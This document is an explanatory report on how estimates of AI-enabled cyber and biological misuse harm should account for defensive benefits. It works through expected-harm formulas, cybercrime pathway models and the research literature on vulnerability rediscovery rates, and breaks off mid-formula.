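# Subtracting defensive benefits from estimates of AI misuse harm

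## Gross and net estimates of AI misuse harm

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders. A criminal can use it to find a flaw in a hospital's software and break in. The company that wrote the software can use the same model to find and repair flaws before a criminal exploits them. A gross estimate of the model's harm counts only the extra break-ins, while a net estimate also subtracts the break-ins that the repairs prevent. The two estimates can be very different for the same model.

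In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a selected group of firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose language model that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) recounts that these firms got access, through a programme named Project Glasswing, before other firms and outside researchers could use anything comparable. An estimate that counts only attackers leaves out any flaws those firms repaired.

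*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally causing harm with an AI system against the developer's intent. Many of the capabilities that make misuse possible are dual-use, meaning they serve protective and harmful ends equally well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even developing AI to protect against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive capabilities. Conversely, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a request to carry out an attack may come from a defender testing their own system.

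### The vocabulary of attack and defence

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, such as a login page that accepts a cleverly malformed password. To use it, an attacker needs an exploit, a method, often a small program, for turning the flaw into access or damage. A patch is code that corrects the flaw. The vendor, the company that makes the software, writes the patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, class this work as preventive maintenance, a routine cost of using computers.

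A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Official definitions differ slightly. *Zero day attack*, from the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, requires that the flaw was previously unknown, while *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from the glossary of VITA, a Virginia state government agency, also covers flaws for which no fix is available. The wider definition is better for estimating harm because a flaw stays open until a fix exists, no matter who knows about it. Even after a zero-day becomes public, when TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* calls it an "n-day", it still works against any machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

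Finding a vulnerability is the first step towards either exploiting or patching it, and a model that finds one does not determine which happens next.

In biology, the attacker's instrument is a pathogen, a virus or microbe that causes disease. Biosurveillance is the continuous collection of health and environmental data, such as hospital admissions, laboratory results or traces of a virus in sewage, to detect outbreaks early. A medical countermeasure is a product that prevents, diagnoses or treats the disease. *Medical Countermeasures (MCMs)*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists vaccines, antibodies, antimicrobial drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment such as gloves. Biological knowledge is also dual-use, because understanding how a virus evades the immune system helps both a vaccine designer and someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous.

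### The expected-harm formula

To compare the two sides one needs a common unit, and the usual choice is expected harm over a year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attack attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm that a successful attack does. The unit of h depends on the domain: they use dollars for cyberattacks and casualties for biological ones. They apply the formula to one type of attack at a time, which they term a pathway, and then add up the pathways.

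Each factor can be broken down further. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split N into the number of people who attempt an attack and the number of attempts each makes, because AI could draw in new attackers and let existing ones work faster. P usually covers a chain of steps that must all succeed. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on success in the previous ones. An attack with four steps and a one-in-two chance at each succeeds about 6% of the time, and if one step is nearly impossible, so is the whole attack, however easy AI makes the rest. Alternative routes raise the chance of success. If a deceptive email works with probability 0.3 and a software flaw, independently, with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44.

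Uplift is the difference that AI makes to the result. One works out the formula with AI and again without it, and subtracts:

ΔE[H] = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

The difference is the offensive uplift when only attackers gain access to AI and defences stay the same. AI can produce this uplift through any of the three factors. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through an example of novices trying to synthesise a dangerous pathogen. It keeps the number of attempts fixed and lets the AI assistant change the probability of success for a given amount of time spent.

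Some authors report uplift as a ratio instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. A ratio helps compare types of attack, but it leaves out how much harm there was to begin with. For this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) prefer absolute increases in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Estimates of gross and net harm need absolute figures in any case, because subtracting a defender's ratio from an attacker's does not give a number of dollars or lives.

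*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on how attackers behave and how vulnerable their targets are. If that is right, an estimate of harm should include the targets' vulnerability as well as what the model can do, and defenders who use AI change that vulnerability.

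### Gross harm, net harm and the baseline

Gross harm is the extra harm attackers cause by using AI, assuming defenders don't use it. Net harm is expected harm when both sides use AI, minus expected harm when neither does. The table works through one pathway with invented numbers.

| Who uses AI | Attempts a year (N) | Probability of success (P) | Harm per success (h), million dollars | Expected harm, million dollars |
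|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 20 |
| Attackers only | 1,500 | 4% | 1 | 60 |
| Attackers and defenders | 1,500 | 1.6% | 1 | 24 |
| Defenders only | 1,000 | 0.8% | 1 | 8 |

Gross harm here is $60 million minus $20 million, or $40 million. Net harm is $24 million minus $20 million, or $4 million. The $36 million difference is the defensive benefit, the harm that defenders prevent by using AI. If defences were somewhat better, net harm would be negative, meaning that this kind of attack would cause smaller losses than it did before AI.

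The defensive benefit has to come from the two rows in which attackers use AI. Defenders who use AI while attackers do not would save 12 million dollars (20 minus 8), a figure that might come from a trial of a defensive tool against ordinary attackers. Subtracting that from the gross 40 million would give a net harm of 28 million, seven times the correct figure. The benefit is larger when attackers also use AI because, in this example, AI-equipped defenders stop the same share of otherwise successful attacks in both situations, and stronger attackers create more of them.

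All of these figures depend on the baseline from which one measures the change. Murray and colleagues use a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become hard to observe, because attackers build AI into their operations in ways that outsiders cannot see. A world without AI may also be the wrong comparison for a company that is about to release a model when many others are already available. Koessler and colleagues leave open whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, and whether a company may count its own earlier models or only those of its competitors. They also warn that if companies count the systems that competitors will probably release later, each could behave recklessly on the ground that the others will.

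The choice of baseline can affect an estimate of net harm more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the developer could restrict the model to vetted defenders, and that these include everyone who needs it. Expected harm would then be 8 million dollars, as shown in the bottom row of the table. With public release it is 24 million, which is 4 million more than with no AI at all and 16 million more than with restricted release. The attacks and repairs under public release are the same in both comparisons.

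A model's release condition is who can use it and under what safeguards. A developer can keep a model internal, offer it to vetted users, or open it to the public through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. It can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Anterola and colleagues represent the release condition as a multiplier on AI-enabled harm. Public API access has a value of 1, restricted access falls below 1, and downloadable weights can exceed 1 because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The multiplier describes how exposed the world is to attackers. Defenders' access also varies with the release condition, so a net estimate would need a second quantity to represent it.

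### Three ways to treat defence

Researchers disagree about which figure should guide decisions, and there are three positions.

One approach is to count harm gross, without subtracting defensive benefits. Anterola and colleagues do this in their cyber model, although they list it among the model's limitations. Koessler and colleagues give a reason for doing so. Some risk-management standards define risk to include good outcomes, but work on thresholds typically uses the word for harm alone and considers benefits earlier, when someone decides how much risk to accept. A technology with large benefits then gets a more lenient limit. On this view, the limit already accounts for defensive benefits, so a company that also subtracted them from its harm estimate before comparing it with the limit would be counting them twice.

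Others would subtract defensive benefits, because an attack that a patch has prevented injures nobody and so should not appear in a forecast of injuries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses this kind of difference when it places elevated risk where AI helps the attacker substantially more than the defender. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that includes defensive capabilities in the risk model, as variables in a network of linked probabilities. Much of this literature uses the phrase "offence-defence balance", which *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds can refer to the propensity to attack, the extent of damage, the difficulty of an operation or the power to coerce. Net harm is narrower than any general notion of balance, and analysts can at least calculate it.

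The remaining position is to report both figures and leave the subtraction to the reader. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) comes close to this. It assesses AI's effect on each step of an attack and, separately, its effect on defence, and only then predicts which side will gain more. Separate figures are useful because net harm is often a small difference between two large and uncertain quantities. In the table, if the defensive benefit were a tenth smaller, net harm would nearly double, and a reader who saw only the net figure of 4 million could not know that.

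The choice between gross and net estimates affects where a developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk model to help set these thresholds. The developer decides how much added harm is tolerable, then finds the capability at which the estimated harm exceeds that limit. If the limit in the example were 10 million dollars a year, the model would be well over it on the gross estimate and well under it on the net estimate. A developer who uses net estimates will tend to set a higher threshold wherever defenders benefit, and that threshold will be too high if the benefit doesn't arrive.

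The choice between gross and net estimates also affects who may use a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that dual-use technology should spread widely where it favours defence, but not where it favours offence and the harm could be catastrophic. Applying this rule requires estimates of both the harm and the defensive benefit. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats a model's release as a game in which the developer moves first, and asks how long defenders should have exclusive access. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) regards access limits as a way to gain time, but doubts that they will last as comparable models spread. Such limits keep the model from some attackers, but also from hospitals and small software firms that are not approved users. A gross estimate counts the attacks prevented by the limits but omits the vulnerabilities these organisations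 would have fixed with the model.

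## How defence enters the expected-harm formula

A defence can lower any of the three factors in expected harm: the number of attempts (N), the probability of success (P) or the harm per success (h). Deterrence lowers N, since some criminals give up when arrests become more likely or the work stops paying. Patching and detection lower P by removing the flaw or catching the intruder in time. Recovery and medical treatment come too late to stop an attack, but they lower h. A company with good backups loses a few days of work instead of its records, and a patient who gets the right drug survives the infection. Luck can also lower h. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, nearly wiped all of the shipping company Maersk's data. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that one backup server in Ghana escaped only because of a local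 power cut.

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves expected harm. Modest defences also compound. If AI helps defenders cut each of the three factors by 20%, expected harm falls to 51% of what it was (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The same holds inside P when an attack requires a chain of steps. Anterola and colleagues give an illustrative chain for taking over a company's network. The attacker gets in with probability 0.6, moves from the first computer to others with probability 0.65, and completes the whole chain 8.4% of the time. If better detection halves the chance of moving between computers, the whole attack succeeds 4.2% of the time. Halving the chance of success at any other required step would have the same effect. A defence achieves less where the attacker has a choice of routes. In the earlier example, the attacker gets in 44% of the time, by email or through a software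 flaw. A patch that removes the flaw completely still leaves the 30% chance through email, so it prevents only about a third of the break-ins.

Attackers' responses and the risk of double counting complicate any attempt to assign a defence to a factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that a higher success rate may attract more attackers, so a defence that lowers P may lower N too. It may instead raise N if attackers make up for their failures with more attempts, which take little effort with AI. Double counting can occur when a defence fits more than one factor. If a security team stops ransomware after it has locked ten computers out of a thousand, one analyst might record a failed attack and another a successful attack with little damage. Either is acceptable, but the benefit should be counted only once.

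### Four cases and the interaction between them

The earlier example showed that testing a defensive tool only against attackers without AI can understate its benefit. An example with rounder numbers makes the size of the error easier to calculate. Without AI, attackers make 100 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. With AI, they make 150 attempts and one in five succeeds. Defenders who use AI halve the success rate against both groups.

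| Who uses AI | N | P | h | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Attackers only | 150 | 20% | $1 million | $30 million |
| Defenders only | 100 | 5% | $1 million | $5 million |
| Both | 150 | 10% | $1 million | $15 million |

Gross harm is $20 million (30 minus 10) and net harm is $5 million (15 minus 10). If the tool's savings were instead measured in a trial against attackers without AI, they would be $5 million, and subtracting them from gross harm would give a net harm of $15 million, three times the correct figure.

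The tool stops five attacks in that trial, but it stops fifteen against attackers with AI. The subtraction leaves out the other ten, which AI made possible.

In general, let H₀ be expected harm without AI. Attackers' use of AI multiplies it by a, which is 3 in the example, and defenders' use multiplies it by d, which is 0.5. Then

Net harm = H₀ × (ad − 1)

Result of the mistaken subtraction = H₀ × (a + d − 2)

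Error = H₀ × (a − 1) × (1 − d)

The error equals gross harm times the share of attacks that the defence stops, here $20 million × 0.5. It is small if AI helps attackers only a little or if the defence is weak. Otherwise it can be larger than net harm, as it is here.

All this assumes that the tool works equally well against both kinds of attacker, which it may not. A filter trained to recognise clumsy fraudulent emails could miss the fluent ones a language model writes. If the filter only cut the success rate of AI-equipped attackers from 20% to 18%, it would save $3 million, less than in the trial. Net harm would be $17 million, which the subtraction would now understate. For some defences, the subtraction is correct. An incident-response team with the staff to stop five intrusions a year will stop five whether it faces ten or thirty. Finding out which case applies requires testing the defence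 against attackers who use AI.

Multiplication also makes it hard to say how much of the outcome each side caused. If attackers adopt AI first, they add $20 million and defenders then remove $15 million. If defenders go first, they remove $5 million and attackers then add $10 million. The final figure is the same in both cases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* faces a similar problem when it divides the change in risk among the factors on the attackers' side. It uses Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. It calculates them on the logarithm of risk, where multiplication becomes addition and the order stops mattering. On that scale, the defenders' halving of P cancels the attackers' doubling of it, and the 50% rise in attempts accounts for all of the net harm, but a limit set in dollars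 still requires the ordinary scale.

Net harm is zero when d = 1/a, so to break even, defenders have to stop a share of 1 − 1/a of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. In the example, that share is two-thirds.

### An estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues estimate the formula's values for cybercrime, using Claude Mythos Preview on a public API as the reference case. They start from $500 billion a year of harm without AI, an estimate from *Global Cybercrime Damages*, which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) wrote for the research organisation GovAI. They divide this sum among ten pathways and five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals who work in bulk to states. For each pathway, they choose how many attempts AI adds and how often those attempts succeed, and they keep h the same.

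Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords, illustrates the calculation. The baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed. Each success causes $10,000 of harm, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 16 million attempts, a 20% increase, and 12% of those succeed, which adds $19.2 billion of harm. Across all ten pathways, the added harm is $67.9 billion.

| Pathways | Harm without AI, billion dollars | Harm AI adds, billion dollars |
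|---|---|---|
| Commodity attacks: phishing, common malware, business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 260 | 49.65 |
| Ransomware and data theft against larger companies | 150 | 18.00 |
| Zero-day, supply-chain, infrastructure and national-scale attacks | 90 | 0.25 |
| Total | 500 | 67.90 |

The $67.9 billion estimate does not subtract the benefits of defensive AI. Anterola and colleagues test what happens if defenders cancel some of the added harm from commodity attacks. They chose these attacks because they judge defensive AI to be most mature there, because large providers can see patterns across many attacks that no single attacker sees. They describe this as their own judgement and cite no measurement for it. Cancelling 25% of the added harm from commodity attacks lowers the total to $55.5 billion, 50% lowers it to $43.1 billion, and 75% lowers it to $30.7 billion.

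Even a complete offset leaves $18.25 billion, because the offsets do not apply to the other pathways. Almost all of this, $18 billion, comes from attacks on larger companies. In the model, AI adds 7,500 such attempts a year, of which 60% succeed and cause $4 million in harm each. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten tries. The illustrative chain of steps described earlier gives a success rate of 8.4%, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet reconcile the two figures. At 8.4%, the harm from these attacks would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

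They compare the remaining $18.25 billion with $1 billion, a figure they borrow from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risk, and conclude that the harm from public access would exceed it even if defenders neutralised every added commodity attack. The arithmetic is right, but they assume that defensive AI does nothing for larger companies, which can usually afford more security than small ones. Defenders would have to stop about 95% of the remaining harm to bring it below $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues concede that their conclusion would need rethinking if defensive AI also reduced attacks on larger companies, and they say a matching model of defence is needed.

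Almost every input is the authors' own assumption, which they expect better data to replace. Only the $500 billion total comes from an outside source, and they chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to it. The large share of commodity attacks is therefore also an assumption. They warn against using the numbers for release decisions without independent validation.

The gross figure may also not be the upper bound they say it is. They apply the higher success rates only to the attempts that AI adds, which assumes that established criminals don't use AI. If the existing 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, AI would add $35.2 billion on that pathway instead of $19.2 billion. Doing the same for every pathway in the first two rows of the table brings the total to about $164 billion. Leaving out existing attackers' gains could lower the estimate by more than leaving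 out defence raises it.

### Should reductions in ordinary crime count?

The offsets also apply only to the harm that AI adds, although most defences would reduce existing harm too. A filter that blocks a fraudulent email blocks it whether a person or a language model wrote it. If AI-equipped defenders can stop a quarter of the new commodity attacks, they can probably stop some of the old ones, which cost $260 billion a year in the model. Applying the same percentage to both new and old attacks changes the result completely.

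| Share of commodity attacks that AI-equipped defenders stop | Harm left if this applies only to AI-added attacks, billion dollars | Net harm if it applies to all commodity attacks, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| 25% | 55.5 | −9.5 |
| 50% | 43.1 | −86.9 |
| 75% | 30.7 | −164.3 |

The break-even share, which also accounts for the added attacks on larger companies, is about 22%, so the sign of the net effect has already changed at 25%. The $67.9 billion of harm that AI adds is 13.6% of the $500 billion baseline, so a 13.6% fall in ordinary cybercrime would cancel it. If the defence worked equally well on ordinary and AI-assisted attacks, a 12% cut would be enough. These percentages stay the same if the true baseline is larger or smaller than $500 billion, because every dollar figure in the model scales with it. They do depend on the assumption about existing attackers.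 Under an assumption that puts the added harm at $164 billion, defenders would have to stop about a quarter of all attacks.

Such savings belong in the sum only if AI caused them. Suppose companies start asking employees for a second proof of identity at login, as they would have done without AI, and fraud falls. Losses are then lower both with and without AI, so the fall cancels out when we subtract one from the other. Comparing this year's losses with last year's would wrongly credit AI with the improvement.

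Net harm is the total harm with AI minus the total harm without it, so it falls when AI prevents a fraud, even one committed without AI. The intended victim benefits as much as if the fraudster had used AI. On this reasoning, the prevented loss has to count, and a calculation that applies defence only to AI-assisted attacks measures neither gross harm nor net harm.

There are good reasons to be uneasy about subtracting the savings from preventing ordinary crime. The people who gain may not be the people who lose. A reduction in fraudulent emails doesn't help a hospital that can't admit patients because of ransomware. A dollar total also counts a million small thefts as equal to one disaster of the same cost, though a government might accept more small thefts to avoid the disaster. And a developer can offset more new harm when there is more ordinary crime to prevent. The savings may still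 be real, but a single total hides too much, so an estimate should list ordinary crime prevented separately from AI-assisted crime prevented for each pathway.

Crime statistics are too imprecise to check the total against. Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion for annual damage from cybercrime. They conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases due to AI, and a 12% fall would be just as hard to detect. They think AI's overall effect on cybercrime could turn out to be beneficial, but say that confirming this will take more modelling and data.

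### Defence spending inside the baseline

The $500 billion includes about $200 billion that individuals lose, another $200 billion that businesses lose and spend on responding to attacks, and $100 billion spent on prevention. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 earlier estimates, then scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world. They used global cybersecurity spending as a stand-in for the cost of defence.

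Including prevention makes sense in a study of what cybercrime costs society. But a total that includes it is a poor starting point for N × P × h, because higher spending on defence raises the baseline even if no additional attack succeeds. If fear of AI led companies to spend 20% more on security, measured harm would rise by $20 billion. If AI made the same protection cheaper, measured harm would fall even though AI had prevented no attacks.

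Anterola and colleagues recognise that the $500 billion baseline includes defence spending, and treat the figure as a rough order of magnitude. But they divide the full sum among their ten pathways as though successful attacks had caused all of it. Since their results scale with the baseline, removing the $100 billion of defence spending would lower the added harm from $67.9 billion to about $54 billion.

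A cleaner method is to give defence its own term:

Total cost = (N × P × h) + C

where C is what defenders spend. In the four-case example, suppose the AI tool costs $2 million a year. With both sides using AI, the total is then $17 million, and the net cost of AI is $7 million instead of $5 million. The tool is still well worth buying, since it prevents $15 million of harm. Anyone who subtracts a defensive benefit should count its price too. C can also rise because of attacks that fail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* observes that a larger volume of attacks may make defence more expensive, and in N × P × h a failed attack costs nothing.

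The baseline is also too narrow because Lukosiute and colleagues leave out what they call indirect costs, which are hard to measure. These include lost working time, lost sales, and deaths when an attack disrupts a hospital. Fast recovery mainly reduces these costs, so a model built on the $500 billion will understate both the harm of a long shutdown and the value of AI that helps a victim get back to work. The line between response and defence is not firm either, since new software counts as a response cost if a company buys it after an attack and as defence if it buys it before.

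### Two models that hold defences fixed

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. The baseline figures come mostly from a period before criminals used AI widely. Cybersecurity experts, and language models playing the part of experts, estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how many attempts they make, their chances of success at each step and the damage. The AI systems available at the time increased total risk in seven of the nine cases.

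These models hold defence constant. The probability that an attacker gets through each step reflects the security that targets had when the data were collected. The modellers leave out new defences, including those that use AI, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Slower adoption by defenders would delay the benefit, but it does not justify setting the benefit to zero permanently. The modellers accept that future work should include defenders, and say that their models can readily be extended to do so. The same experts could be asked how much AI-equipped defenders would reduce the probability for each step when attackers also use AI. This would avoid the interaction error, because the answers would describe the case where both sides have AI.

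Halstead and Righetti study a rarer danger, worms that copy themselves from computer to computer and destroy or lock data. Their model combines the attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage that follows. The first two give the chance that somebody launches a major worm, so they correspond to N and P. Damage corresponds to h, which is where existing security enters. Newer versions of Windows resisted the worms of 2017, which is partly why Halstead and Righetti set the ceiling for a future worm's damage no higher than roughly $150 billion.

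The model has no variable for defenders who use AI. Halstead and Righetti instead judge in prose whether AI would help attackers or defenders at each stage of finding, exploiting and fixing flaws. They expect the risk to rise at first, because users are slow to install patches, and find the later effect ambiguous.

They also surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering in each round. They asked respondents to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write exploits powerful enough for a major worm. The median expert's forecast of annual damage rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median forecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. These figures may already subtract some benefit from defensive use, because anyone in the scenario could download the model, including defenders, and some respondents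 mentioned that AI helps both sides. There is no way to tell how much they subtract, if anything.

Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausibly high, since major worms have caused only about $1 billion of damage a year on average since 2009. They put more weight on their other methods, including the model, in which AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The survey's proportions are still informative. To bring damage back to its starting level, defenders would have to prevent a further 78% of it on the experts' figures and 70% on the forecasters', compared with 12% for cybercrime as a whole. Savings on ordinary attacks could not make up much of the difference, because AI-equipped defenders would save only about $1 billion a year even if they prevented every major worm that would have occurred without AI.

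## When finding a software flaw prevents an attack

A company that uses AI to search software for flaws can easily count the ones it finds, but fixing many of them prevents no attacks, because attackers would never have noticed them. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, ties the value of a report to how severe the flaw is and how likely attackers were to exploit it before another well-meaning researcher reported it.

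Getting from flaws found to harm prevented takes a chain of factors:

Harm prevented = (F × s × r × h) − L

F is the number of flaws defenders find, and s is the share they fix. r is the probability that an attacker would otherwise have found and used a given flaw. h is the harm per exploited flaw, counting every attack that uses it. L is the harm from attackers who learn of flaws through disclosure. For example, when a vendor publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to identify the flaw, then attack people who have not yet installed the patch.

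Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws and fix 80% of them, and each exploited flaw does $1 million of harm. Attackers turn 5% of the 800 patches into attacks on people who are slow to install them. Each of these 40 flaws costs the victims $500,000, so L is $20 million.

| | Low rediscovery | High rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed | 800 | 800 |
| Probability that an attacker would have found and used each one | 2% | 20% |
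| Harm avoided, million dollars | 16 | 160 |
| Harm from disclosure, million dollars | 20 | 20 |
| Harm prevented, million dollars | −4 | 140 |

Defenders find and fix the same number of flaws in both cases, but the search does slightly more harm than good in one and prevents $140 million of harm in the other. Its harm and benefit are equal when r is 2.5%.

In an estimate of net harm, r has to describe attackers who use AI. If AI makes flaws easier to find, a rate based on attackers without AI will be too low. The estimate of harm avoided may still be too high, because attackers who lose one flaw can switch to another route. If half the attackers did this and caused as much damage as before, the estimate would fall from $160 million to $80 million.

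### Rescorla's argument against finding flaws

In the early 2000s, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether finding and publishing flaws reduces intrusions at all. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, and attackers exploit machines that lack it, at a cost of C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there may be no cost, because perhaps nobody else will ever find the flaw. But with probability p an attacker does find it. He exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a patch anyway, which adds C_pub. Reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost only if

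p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret and public phases cost the same, p has to exceed 50%, but it only has to exceed 10% if the secret phase costs nine times as much. The worked example above has a much lower break-even rate because it assumes that disclosure costs $25,000 for each flaw fixed, while a flaw that an attacker finds first costs $1 million. So the argument depends as much on the relative cost of the two phases as on rediscovery.

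Rescorla expected p, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw, to be very small. If a program has a huge number of flaws and people search more or less at random, two people will rarely find the same one. Finding flaws would also barely reduce the number left, so the rate of discovery would stay level as the program aged. He tested this with a US government database of flaws. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no clear decline. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. Combining all the data, which exaggerates any decline, suggested that half the flaws would be found in roughly three years.

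Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, people prefer a cost later to the same cost now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would cost at least 12% more than discovery by a researcher. At a rate of 12%, it would have to cost about 52% more. He doubted that the difference was so large, partly because of a claim that secret flaws become public after about a month.

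Later evidence contradicts that claim. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a rare collection of zero-days that their holders had kept secret. According to The Intercept (2017), the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, and about a quarter survived for a decade or more. An attacker with years to use a flaw can do far more damage than one with a month, so C_priv may be much larger than Rescorla supposed. But the long lives support his other premise, since they mean that outsiders seldom found these flaws.

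Rescorla limited his conclusion to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw. He thought automatic discovery might well be worthwhile and noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2005, Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* with evidence on how many flaws remain undiscovered and how often different people find the same one. To estimate the number remaining, he used OpenBSD, an operating system whose public records show when each piece of code changed. He fitted ten statistical models to 39 flaws that came to light over 30 months. The two that fitted acceptably implied that only about 4 or 11 flaws remained.

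Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years and found strong evidence that reported flaws declined, though later and more slowly than Ozment had first estimated. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, then weakened the statistical case, because the usual tests assume that discoveries are independent, but one discovery often leads people to look for similar flaws. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both become more secure with time. Defenders can apparently deplete the supply of flaws in well-maintained software, though it takes years.

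To measure rediscovery, Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited people outside the company with reporting 182 flaws, and at least two people had independently reported 14 of these (7.7%) before the patch came out. This count probably misses some cases, since Microsoft may not have credited every reporter and usually finished a patch within three months. Rediscovery is therefore not negligible, but if its probability p were 7.7%, Rescorla's inequality would still require secret exploitation to do at least twelve times as much harm as public exploitation.

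In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) assembled a larger set of more than 2,600 flaws. An earlier version of the paper put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, but they revised the overall rate down to 12.7%. In 2015, researchers from MIT, Harvard, Facebook and HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, presented another estimate based on a simulation of the zero-day market. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* gives the simulation's figures for the overlap between flaws that attackers and defenders find.

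| Source | Flaws | Rediscovery or overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products, 2002–2004, before the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret zero-days | 5.7% a year |
| Herr and colleagues | Whole collection | 12.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| HackerOne model, from Threatpost | Young software | 9% |
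| HackerOne model, from Threatpost | Mature software | 0.8% |

None of these figures is exactly r. Ozment studied people who reported flaws to the vendor, so his rate measures how often defenders duplicate each other's work. But the RAND study, as quoted in a critique by the security company Flashpoint, suggests that people who want to exploit flaws privately look for different ones from people who plan to report them.

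The RAND rate measures overlap in the opposite direction from r. As CyberScoop explains it, 5.7% is the chance that somebody else finds and discloses a flaw from the secret collection within a year. The chain needs r, the chance that an attacker finds a flaw that a defender has found. Suppose attackers hold 200 flaws and defenders find 2,000 in a year, including 11 of those 200. Defenders have then found 5.5% of the attackers' flaws, but only 0.55% of the defenders' discoveries were flaws that attackers already held. The second figure leaves out flaws that attackers would have found later, so r is higher than 0.55%.

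Multiplying a rediscovery rate measured over a few months does not give a reliable yearly rate. Herr and colleagues found that over 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. Some flaws are easy to find or are in places where many people are looking, and the rest may stay hidden for years.

The result of the worked example depends heavily on whether the software is young or mature. If attackers used every flaw in the overlap, a rate of 9% would prevent $52 million of harm, while 0.8% would cause a net loss of $13.6 million. These figures come from a simulation, so they show how much software age could matter but don't measure its effect. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* concludes that better tools deplete the attackers' stockpile more efficiently than extra people do. The modellers assumed that expert attackers mostly work without tools,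 which is a poor assumption once attackers have AI. All of these rates describe human researchers using the tools available by 2017.

### Why equal growth helps attackers first

AI could greatly increase how much both sides search. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study what happens when both efforts grow together. They start from a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments:

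E[S] = f(A, D)

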